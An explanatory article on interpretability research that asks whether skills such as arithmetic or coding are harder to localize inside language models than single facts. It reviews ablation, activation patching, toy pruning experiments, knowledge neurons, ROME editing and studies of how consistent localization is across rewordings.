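# Whether skills are harder to localize than facts in language models

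## Facts, skills and what it means to localize them

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets billions of numbers in the network, and nobody decides in advance what any of them will do. Localization is the attempt to find which parts of the network account for something the model knows or can do. People who can locate a wrong fact or a dangerous ability may be able to correct the fact or remove the ability.

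Researchers have looked for both single facts and whole skills, such as arithmetic or coding, in language models, and they disagree about which are harder to find. Some expect skills to be harder because many tasks share the same general-purpose parts, while others expect them to be easier because thousands of examples of a skill activate the same parts. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers use "localized" to describe several different findings.

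### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and this vector travels up through the stack. Researchers call the travelling vector the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each of the two reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the stream *h*:

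*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Because every step is an addition, the stream at the top equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have written into it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Localization is worth attempting because each part's output is a separate term in this sum, which an experimenter can delete or replace. Later layers read the altered stream, so their outputs can change too. At the top, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

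An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head compares the token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that token and the ones before it, turns the matches into weights, and takes a weighted sum of their "value" vectors. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each entry in the longer vector is an MLP neuron. The word "neuron" could refer to any single number inside the network, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses it only for these entries, because earlier work had found interpretable features there.

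Localization studies usually look at attention heads and MLP neurons, which differ a lot in size. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*), and far more neurons. Localizing a skill to five heads is therefore a different claim from localizing a fact to five neurons.

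Neither unit corresponds neatly to one concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations must overlap. If that is right, switching off one neuron may disrupt several concepts at once, and a concept that looks scattered across neurons may still be represented compactly as a direction in the residual stream.

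Components also work together, and connected components that jointly produce a behavior form a circuit. For example, in the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. In a small transformer with two attention layers, one head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A later head, the induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed B last time and copies it. Copying an earlier token is a primitive, a simple operation that several skills may use.

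### Facts and skills

A fact association is a stored link between a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A model shows it has this link when it continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure on inputs the model has not seen before. Four-digit addition, such as 4,817 + 2,956, is a fair test of a skill because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model that adds nearly all of them correctly is very unlikely to have memorized each sum.

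The line between facts and skills is blurry, because skills can rely on stored facts and recalling a fact is itself a procedure. A model may well store the product of 7 and 8 exactly as it stores a capital city, as a link between "7 × 8" and "56". Multiplying 347 by 86 is a skill, but the school method involves looking up a dozen such links. To finish "The Colosseum is in the city of", a model has to assemble the subject from several tokens, identify that the answer should be a city and not a country, and retrieve the right attribute. It can use the same procedure for the Louvre, so although the link between the Colosseum and Rome is a fact, the procedure for retrieving it looks much more like a skill. Bair and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they define a capability as behavior that does not rely *solely* on factual knowledge or memorization.

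### Three tools

Ablation is the bluntest tool. It takes a trained model, a choice of components and a set of test questions. The experimenter sets the output of those components to zero, changes nothing else, and runs the questions again. Out comes the ablation drop:

drop on task *T* = accuracy of the intact model on *T* − accuracy of the ablated model on *T*

If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly before ablation and 50% after, the drop is 30 percentage points. The drop is negative if ablation improves accuracy. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for heads whose removal helps. By ablating at most three heads, they raised the accuracy of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic questions that were not used to choose the heads, a drop of minus 13.1 points. Some components evidently reduce performance on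 a task, so a small drop from ablating a group may be the net result of a real loss and a real gain.

Zero is also an odd value to substitute for a component's output. If that output is normally far from zero, zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, and the model may do worse for that reason alone. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this sort of analysis, includes a warning about this. A common alternative is mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it slightly more principled. They also distrust accuracy as a measure for exploratory work. Many components usually contribute a little each, and accuracy changes only when one of them tips the answer from right to wrong.

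Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the value saved from the Louvre run, and measures the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. She repeats this for each component of interest. Features the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location, stay fixed, so patching can separate the effect of the landmark from the effect of those features, which ablation cannot do.

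The property that patching locates depends on how the two prompts differ. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds where the model represents the language, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds the part of the model that selects the attribute. Two studies of "the same fact" can therefore disagree just because they varied different things.

Patching every component of a large model takes a long time, since each test needs a fresh run. Attribution scores are the cheap substitute. A gradient measures how much some output, say the logit for "Rome", would shift if an internal number moved slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between two runs gives an estimate of what patching would have shown:

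score ≈ gradient of the output with respect to the activation × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The "clean" run uses the right prompt, and the "corrupted" run uses the altered one. The method takes a model, a pair of such prompts and an output to track, and it scores every connection in the network using two forward runs and one backward pass. The scores can mislead where the response is nonlinear or where components interact, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and removing a component is not a small change. Barez and colleagues recommend checking the scores against the effects of real interventions, for instance by correlating the two.

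### Five senses of "localized"

Researchers who report that a fact or skill is localized in certain components may mean that those components are few, necessary, sufficient, consistent across examples, or specific to that fact or skill. None of these properties guarantees the others.

Localizing a behavior to a few components means little without knowing how much of the behavior they account for. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing the number of components against the performance they recover, so that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is a better result than recovering 90% with 10%.

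A set of components is necessary if the model loses the fact or skill without it. The ablation drop measures this directly, and dividing the drop by the intact accuracy gives the fraction lost. Barez and colleagues add that the experimenter should compare the result with that of ablating the same number of random components, since any damage may reduce accuracy. Redundancy can make the drop understate what a component contributes, so a small drop is weak evidence that the component was doing nothing. Some models have backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then make up for part of its contribution. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 0.7 of the missing contribution, so the drop reflected only 0.3 of what the original component normally supplied.

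To test whether a set is sufficient, the experimenter leaves it alone and disables everything else, or patches clean values from the set into a corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns. A set can pass this test and fail the test for necessity, or the reverse. Suppose an output needs both component A and component B. Corrupting either one breaks the behavior, so both are necessary, but restoring only one doesn't bring the behavior back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behavior back, and corrupting one has no effect. In real models, Bair and colleagues found small sets of heads that tasks depended on heavily, but performance was poor when they kept those heads and knocked out most of the rest. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance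 in the behavior.

Consistency concerns whether the same components matter on other examples. For a fact, the other examples are rewordings, so "France's capital is" should depend on the same components as "The capital of France is". For a skill, they are new problems, such as another sum or another program. These tests are not equally demanding, so researchers comparing facts and skills need to state which one they used. Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Many studies average scores over a whole dataset to reduce noise and then report one circuit for the task, but a component can have a fairly high average score because it matters greatly on a third of the examples and not at all on the others.

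That leaves specificity, which compares the drop on the target with the drop on other tasks. Barez and colleagues express it as a share:

specificity = size of the drop on the target ÷ sum of the sizes of the drops on all tasks tested, target included

A value near 1 means that nearly all the damage was to the target. The following table gives invented numbers for a model with two components, A and B. An experimenter ablates them one at a time to find where the model performs addition.

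| Task (invented figures) | Intact accuracy | Without A | Drop | Without B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80% | 20% | 60 | 35% | 45 |
| Writing code | 60% | 15% | 45 | 58% | 2 |
| Reading comprehension | 75% | 30% | 45 | 74% | 1 |
| Capital cities | 90% | 40% | 50 | 88% | 2 |

A is necessary for addition but not specific to it. Without A, the model loses three quarters of its addition accuracy, so someone who tested only addition would pick A. But A's specificity is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.30, barely above the 0.25 that equal damage to all four tasks would give. Losing B harms addition less, and B's specificity is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.90.

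Real models contain components like A. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ablated a single head in the second layer, L1H29, and accuracy fell by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on general benchmarks. On word problems the model often repeated one sentence of its own reasoning, and on one set of coding tasks it kept returning a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question. These failures don't look mathematical, and the head apparently supports something that coherent answers in general require. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and filter them out before reporting which heads belong to a task.

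The share depends heavily on which other tasks go into the sum. Bair and colleagues use four general benchmarks, which cover everyday sentence completion, yes-or-no reading questions, school science and a broad range of exam subjects. An ablation that doesn't affect any of the four might still badly damage subtraction or clock reading, which only testing those skills would reveal. For a fact like the capital of France, the most informative controls are related facts, such as the capital of Belgium or the river that runs through Paris. Multiple-choice tests add a further distortion. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy near 25%, so a model that starts at 40% can lose only about 15 points.

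Shared parts would make skills less specific, but repeated use of the same parts would make them more consistent, so both sides of the dispute could be right. The question is in which of the five senses, if any, skills are harder to localize than facts.

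## The two arguments, and a toy network that tests them

Both sides of the dispute rely on assumptions about how a network organizes its computations. These assumptions are hard to check in a large language model, because nobody knows in advance which parts its skills share. An experimenter who trains a small network on artificial tasks has a much better idea, because she designed the tasks.

### The composition argument

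The composition argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A skill consists of primitives that work together.
2. Many skills use the same primitives.
3. Therefore, removing the parts of one skill harms other skills.

Bair and colleagues assume something like the first premise when they describe mathematical reasoning and code generation as needing coordinated computation across many components, unlike simple fact retrieval. The usual argument for the second premise is that a network of limited size does better to learn a computation once and reuse it wherever it helps, as Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) point out in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They conjecture, but did not test, that a language model has a fairly small stock of widely used routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, and a much larger number of specialized ones that build on them,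 such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop.

The best toy evidence for shared primitives comes from neuroscience. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time, on 15 tasks like those researchers give to animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, remembers it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. The networks used the same ring of stable states to remember the direction in both tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster of units that handled delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response, as the composition argument predicts. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared parts, which suggests that the sharing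 isn't just a result of having too few units.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because disabling a skill doesn't require removing *all* of its parts. Suppose a skill S uses ten primitives in series, each of which needs the previous one's output and has no substitute. Four other skills also use eight of the ten, and only S uses the remaining two. The model scores 80% on each of the five skills, and would score zero on any skill whose chain is broken.

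| What the experimenter ablates | Drop on S | Drop on each other skill | Specificity | Primitives to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten primitives | 80 | 80 | 0.20 | 10 |
| One shared primitive | 80 | 80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Both private primitives | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| One private primitive | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Cutting one private link disables S completely and spares everything else, even though S shares 80% of its parts.

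This solution has limits. If the model has a backup for the private link, cutting the link will do less than the table suggests. A skill may also have no private primitive and differ from other skills only in how it combines shared ones. MemoryAnti, a task in Driscoll and colleagues' study, is an example. The network must remember a direction and respond in the opposite one, and other tasks use both parts. MemoryAnti's only private part is its rule input, a vector that switches the network into that task. In a network of 256 units, this vector has 256 numbers, compared with 65,536 weights between the units.

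A link that small can take little training to restore. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on just two tasks, which together contained the parts that MemoryAnti needs. They then trained only the new rule input, with everything else frozen. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks without the "opposite direction" part learned it much more slowly or failed.

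Minniti and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that helps to explain this. Under simplifying assumptions about gradient descent, the time a network needs to acquire a computation is roughly

time to acquire ∝ conditional complexity ÷ demand

Conditional complexity is how hard the computation is to learn given what the network can already do, and demand is the fraction of training examples that need it. Cutting one link out of ten leaves the other nine in place, so the missing link has low conditional complexity. Retraining on S alone also raises demand to 1, which is a 10,000-fold increase if one example in 10,000 needed the link during the original training.

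Something similar happens after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and Lubana found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a minimal "wrapper" on top, which can make a capability seem lost, but a few gradient steps on a relevant task bring it back. Capabilities can also return after components are deleted. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), models that had lost neurons important for recognizing names regained their performance with retraining, and other neurons came to represent the lost concepts.

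So a skill can be disabled precisely even if it shares primitives with other skills. But a precise change may be easy to reverse, while removing the primitives harms the other skills. Facts have part of the same problem, since recalling a fact also combines a link specific to that fact with a general retrieval procedure. However, restoring that link brings back only the one fact, and whoever restores it must already know the fact. With a skill, a modest set of worked examples might restore the missing link, and with it the answers to millions of problems that weren't among the examples.

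### The footprint argument

The footprint argument is that skills are easier to localize than facts, provided the model uses the same components each time, because experimenters can test a skill on many more examples. They can test addition on thousands of different sums, but they have only a handful of natural ways to ask for the capital of France.

Suppose that ablating a certain head lowers the logit of the right answer by 0.2 on average. Suppose also that the measured change varies from prompt to prompt, for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. On one prompt the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2, and the head's contribution is invisible. Averaging over *n* independent prompts leaves the effect as it is and divides the noise by √*n*:

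signal-to-noise ratio = effect × √*n* ÷ noise

The ratio is 0.2 × 20 ÷ 1 = 4 with 400 addition problems and 0.6 with nine paraphrases of a question about France.

This difference matters a lot in a search over many components, because some of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B will look important by chance. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.1 lets through about one useless head in the whole search. A head with a ratio of 4 passes that threshold about 82% of the time, and one with a ratio of 0.6 passes less than 1% of the time.

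This calculation depends heavily on the prompts being independent. Researchers often generate test problems from one template, so any quirk of the template affects every prompt. If the noise on any two prompts has a correlation of 0.1, the ratio for 400 prompts falls from 4 to about 0.63, which is only slightly higher than nine independent paraphrases would give, and adding more prompts from the same template barely raises it.

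The argument also assumes that the effects are the same size. If a fact depends on a few neurons, and ablating one of them changes the logit by 2, four independent paraphrases are enough for a ratio of 4. It also assumes that the components are the same each time, which a high average doesn't guarantee.

If the experimenter tried to make up for the shortage of paraphrases by testing 400 capital cities, she would get a clear result, but it would show which components retrieve capitals in general rather than where the model stores the one fact she is studying. The link between Paris and France contributes to only one of the 400 questions, so it disappears in the average.

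Even when a skill is easy to detect, it may be hard to separate from other skills, because averaging removes noise but not overlap. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 to addition and 0.2 to writing code. Four hundred prompts of each kind give a ratio of 4 for both skills, so the experimenter can be fairly confident that ablating this head will harm both. The head L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B is very easy to detect, but it would be a poor choice for someone trying to remove only mathematics, because it also supports code and general benchmarks.

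More data helps if a private component exists. To tell a head that serves only addition from one that serves both skills, the experimenter compares the head's averages on the two tasks. The difference contains the noise of both averages, so she needs about 800 prompts per task, instead of 400, to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. But if every component that matters for addition also matters for code, more prompts won't reveal a private one.

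### What the arguments predict

Applied to the five senses of localization, the arguments disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

| Sense | Composition argument | Footprint argument |
|---|---|---|
| Few components | Skills need more components than facts, because they use a whole chain of primitives | No clear prediction: more data also reveals components with tiny effects |
| Necessary | Yes, for any link that has no substitute | Yes on average, unless backups take over |
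| Sufficient | Only the whole chain is sufficient, and the private parts alone achieve nothing | No prediction |
| Consistent | Consistency may well be high, since every example can use the same chain | Higher for skills than for facts |
| Specific | Lower for skills than for facts | No prediction |

Finding the same components on every addition problem therefore doesn't refute the composition argument, and finding that those components also serve other skills doesn't refute the footprint argument. Evidence against the composition argument would be related skills that use separate components. The footprint argument would be weaker if different examples of one skill depended on different components.

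### Sparse parity

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task called compositional multitask sparse parity to study how skills build on one another. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The task is "sparse" because only a few bits of the input matter, and the network has to learn which ones.

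Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Every control bit has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and these sets never overlap. The right answer is the parity of all the positions whose control bits are on. Take three control bits and nine task bits, and suppose the first control bit has positions 1, 4 and 8, the second has 2, 5 and 9, and the third has 3, 6 and 7. With the task bits 101100101, some inputs and answers are:

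| Full input | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 101100101 | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 101100101 | 2, 5, 9 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 110 101100101 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Michaud and colleagues call a task atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are. The composite answer in the last row is also the parity of the two atomic answers above it, 0 and 1. A network that can do the atomic tasks can therefore do the composite one by combining their results, which makes the atomic tasks natural building blocks for the composite skill.

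The main training experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, each assigned four positions. With all four control bits on, the network has to compute the parity of 16 bits. Learning this directly is extremely hard because there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and the parity of any wrong choice, even one that is off by a single position, matches the right answer only half the time. An atomic task involves only four positions, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways.

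Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each a plain MLP with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on equal amounts of the four atomic tasks and the composite task. Of the 40, 27 learned the composite task within two billion samples, typically within 200 million. When the networks trained on the composite task alone, none of the 40 learned it within two billion samples, even though every sample was now of that task.

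This fits the premise that skills consist of primitives. The first hidden layer could compute the four atomic parities and the next layer could combine them, so the network never has to find all 16 positions at once. But broad training evidently also helps in some way other than composition across layers. Networks with a single hidden layer have no later layer to combine the parities, yet 19 out of 40 still learned the composite task when the atomic tasks were included. They were slower than the deeper networks but, as Michaud and colleagues point out, faster than networks that saw only composite samples.

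They also warn that the task where they saw this effect is "fairly contrived", and that it isn't clear whether real tasks show an effect this strong. People do train good specialized models on narrow data in many domains, such as self-driving, without first training them on general internet text.

### Pruning one skill and keeping another

Michaud and colleagues used the same kind of network to test whether two skills are separable. They used six control bits with three positions each, and trained networks on two families of tasks. The first family contained atomic tasks 0, 1 and 2 and their composite, and the second contained atomic tasks 3, 4 and 5 and their composite. They aimed to keep the first composite and remove the second.

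They removed each hidden neuron one at a time and measured how much the loss (the network's error) changed on the composite task they wanted to keep. Then they deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy usually fell quickly, so they trained the pruned network on that task for another 1,000 steps. This is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so if performance recovered, some of the original mechanism must have survived. Retraining is a stricter test of removal than measuring accuracy right after pruning, because accuracy can be low even when most of the parts behind a skill are intact.

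Even when they pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the wanted composite, a little more training could often recover some performance on the unwanted one. The result depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In some networks, the same procedure removed the unwanted skill robustly.

The two families have no task bits in common, and neither composite needs an answer that the other family computes. Yet some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families, and the composition argument doesn't explain that overlap. Such neurons appeared in the first hidden layer as well as the second, so the overlap can't come only from a common final step that produces the output. Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep its circuits in separate sets of neurons. If so, skills can be entangled without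 having any primitive in common, and overlap between two skills in a language model isn't enough to show that they share one.

The method may exaggerate the entanglement because it scores neurons one at a time, which misses cases where two neurons can substitute for each other. Michaud and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated pruning strategy might separate the skills better.

They had more success when they changed the network before pruning it. They trained it further on the wanted composite while adding a penalty called group lasso to the loss:

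total loss = loss on the wanted task + *λ* × *R*(*θ*)

*R*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> √(Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>²)

Here *θ* stands for all the network's weights, and each group *g* holds one neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The square root of the sum of squares is the length of that group, so the penalty adds up the lengths over all neurons. The number *λ*, which was 0.001 in this experiment, sets the strength of the penalty.

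The penalty favors using fewer neurons. Two neurons whose weights have lengths 3 and 4 give a penalty of 7. If one neuron of length 5 could do the same work, the sum of the squared weights would be the same (9 + 16 = 25), but the penalty would fall to 5. The penalty also pushes a neuron's weights toward zero equally hard whether their length is small or large, so a neuron that contributes little to the wanted task tends to shrink to zero.

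After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network much further without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. Further training therefore undid the entanglement in these networks, but it did so by erasing the unwanted skill rather than moving it to separate neurons. The training data contained only the skill to be kept, and the penalty removed whatever that skill didn't need. Somebody who wanted to remove one skill from a language model and keep all the others would have to include everything worth keeping in the training data.

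These networks are also tiny. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model to keep only its ability to predict Python code, they didn't find a distinct set of Python neurons.

### Do subtasks get their own subnetworks?

Other researchers have tested whether networks trained on synthetic tasks use a separate part for each subtask. Several learn a mask, a list of which weights or activations to keep, without changing the trained network. If a small set of weights or activations can perform one subtask but not another, and removing that set harms only the first, then the first subtask has its own subnetwork.

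An early study of this kind found less sharing than one would expect from the composition argument. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One set of weights could have handled both sums, but the networks learned addition separately for each. In a recurrent network, removing the weights that the first sum needed cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the second sum at 100%. In a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, the figures were 20% and 94%. Sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they involved the same operation.

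To reuse one adder, those networks would have had to learn to route both pairs of numbers to it. A transformer can do this more easily because it applies the same weights at every position in the text, so one set of components can process numbers wherever they occur. The double-addition result is therefore weak evidence about language models. But Csordás and colleagues also studied transformers that translated simple commands into sequences of actions, and found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations.

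In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) gave networks tasks that combine two rules. In one task, the network has to pick the odd one out of four pictures of shapes. In the other three pictures, one shape is both inside another and touching it. The network might have separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or it might have learned what the right pictures look like as a whole. Across several image networks and BERT-Small, a small language model, they often found a subnetwork that handled one rule and not the other, and removing it usually hurt performance on that rule more than on the other. The separation was rarely perfect, and some results were no clearer than those from networks with random weights.

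One task combined "touching" with a rule about the number of shapes. The network seemed to detect touching in a small subnetwork that could be removed cleanly, while its handling of number was spread much more widely. So two parts of the same task differed in how well they could be localized within one network. Lepori and colleagues also found that language models first trained on general text formed separate subnetworks more reliably than models trained from scratch, but they saw no such benefit in image networks.

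In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million weights on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neuron activations, or circuit, that could still perform it. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of activations in both by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.20 and 0.30 for most pairs, and between 0.36 and 0.42 for reversing, swapping and shifting.

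Some overlap would occur by chance. The largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.24. Smaller circuits would overlap less by chance, so 0.36 to 0.42 probably reflects real sharing, but the figures for the other pairs are harder to interpret. The copying circuit is better evidence of a shared primitive. It was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others, several of which could copy strings when tested on their own. Mondorf and colleagues also merged the circuit for reversing a string with the one for repeating it. Neither circuit alone could output a string with its last symbol doubled, but the merged circuit did so 78% of the time.

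Circuits with high overlap couldn't always perform each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest overlaps, but they did worse on other tasks than several circuits with less overlap. As in the sparse-parity networks, tasks seem able to share neurons without sharing a computation.

The training data may determine which of these patterns a network ends up with. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on a more elaborate parity task, in which the answer to a "child" task depends on the answer to a "parent" task. A network can learn the parent first and build on it, or learn the child directly as a shortcut. When questions about the child were only slightly more common than those about the parent, networks learned the parents first, and their progress was consistent with reuse. When questions about the child were five times as common, networks learned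 most of the children first, and the shortcut explanation fitted better. Minniti and colleagues inferred this from the order and speed of learning, without ablating anything, and they used only three random seeds. If the pattern holds more widely, whether a language model uses the same primitive for arithmetic and for code may depend partly on how often each appeared in its training data.

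## How well single facts can be localized

Testing whether skills are harder to localize than facts requires knowing how well facts can be localized, and researchers disagree about that too. In early studies, they traced a fact to a few neurons or a single layer. They later found that rewording the question often changes which neurons matter. In more recent experiments, they have again found small sets of components, but it is less clear whether those components store facts or only give access to them.

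### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons behind single facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, describe how the method works. It takes a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and gives every MLP neuron an attribution score for the right answer. The experimenter runs the prompt and records the neuron's activation, *a*. She then resets the activation to zero and raises it back to *a* in small steps. At each step she measures the gradient of *P*, the probability of "Paris", with respect to the activation. The score is

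score = *a* × average gradient of *P* between 0 and *a*

A single gradient at *a* could understate the neuron's effect. If the neuron has already pushed *P* close to its maximum, a small further change has almost no effect, even though *P* might fall a lot without the neuron. Averaging the gradient over the whole path avoids this problem. With small enough steps, the score equals the drop in *P* when that one neuron is ablated by setting it to zero. If *P* falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is 0.15.

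The neurons with the highest scores are the fact's "knowledge neurons". Dai and colleagues used several paraphrases of each fact, which helps exclude neurons that respond to one particular wording. They then checked the result by changing the knowledge neurons' activations. Setting them to zero should make the right answer less likely, and doubling them should make it more likely.

### Causal tracing and ROME

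Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", it involves three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the state of the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the vectors for "The Colosseum" before the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Rome" falls.
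3. In the restoration run, she adds the noise again but puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and checks whether the probability of "Rome" recovers.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is. This is mainly a test of sufficiency.

Meng and colleagues then edited facts with a method called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a kind of lookup table. A vector *k* that represents the subject goes in, and a vector that adds information about the subject to the residual stream comes out. To make a model say that the Colosseum is in Paris, ROME works out an output *v* that would lead to "Paris", and changes *W* so that *k* produces it. The simplest change that does this is

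*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives the intended output *v*. Any input at right angles to *k* gives the same output as before, so unrelated facts should stay unchanged. Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles to *k*, so the full method corrects for the inputs the layer usually receives.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer causal tracing picks out doesn't predict where editing works best. The success of such edits therefore doesn't confirm, as it had seemed to, that the traced layer stored the fact. Huang and colleagues later found a similar result in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, where editing other layers worked about as well as editing layer 5, the one ROME normally edits.

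Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can succeed at any layer that can add "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh "Rome", even if "Rome" came from elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* supply a fact, but not that it did so before the edit. Causal tracing may still be right about where the information flows, but editing can't confirm it.

### Rewording the question

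If a few neurons store a fact, localization should find the same neurons however the question is worded. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with 1,000 facts, each worded five ways. They located each fact separately for each wording and measured the overlap between pairs of wordings. The overlap was 37.3% for knowledge neurons, 32.7% for the three layers that causal tracing ranked highest, and 7.2% for knowledge circuits, a method from Yao and colleagues (2024) that removes unimportant connections until a circuit for the fact remains. Huang and colleagues conclude that single facts can't be localized but argue that capabilities can.

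These percentages are hard to compare because the methods choose from pools of very different sizes. GPT-J has 28 layers, so two random sets of three layers would overlap by about 11%. It also has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, of which the knowledge-neuron method picked about 15 per prompt. Two random sets of 15 would almost never share a neuron, whereas an overlap of 37.3% means that two wordings typically share five or six. That is too many to be a coincidence, but the shared neurons may not be specific to the fact. Some might respond to any question about a person's native language, for example. Comparing questions about different people's native languages would help to test this.

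Huang and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Dai and colleagues had used, and did the same to equal numbers of random neurons.

| Intervention and expected effect | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling activations makes the right answer more likely | 85.1% of cases | 72.3% of cases |
| Zeroing activations makes the right answer less likely | 72.4% of cases | 82.6% of cases |

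Doubling the knowledge neurons raised the probability of the answer somewhat more often than doubling random ones, but zeroing them lowered it less often than zeroing random ones. These figures count only the direction of the change. A fall in probability from 0.60 to 0.59 counts as much as a fall to 0.05, so the knowledge neurons could have much larger effects than random ones. Even so, a method that reliably found the neurons a fact depends on shouldn't do worse than random selection at making the answer less likely.

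The circuits also did poorly. When Huang and colleagues used only a fact's circuit to recall it, the right answer came first in 12.3% of cases. The circuits that succeeded contained an average of 2.6% of the model's parameters, or about 150 million, which is a lot for one fact.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked at consistency across all the wordings of a fact at once. Their score is

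consistency score = neurons located for more than one wording ÷ neurons located for at least one wording

One study used three localization methods and counted a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. Under all three methods, 42% of the facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, the inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged less than 0.2.

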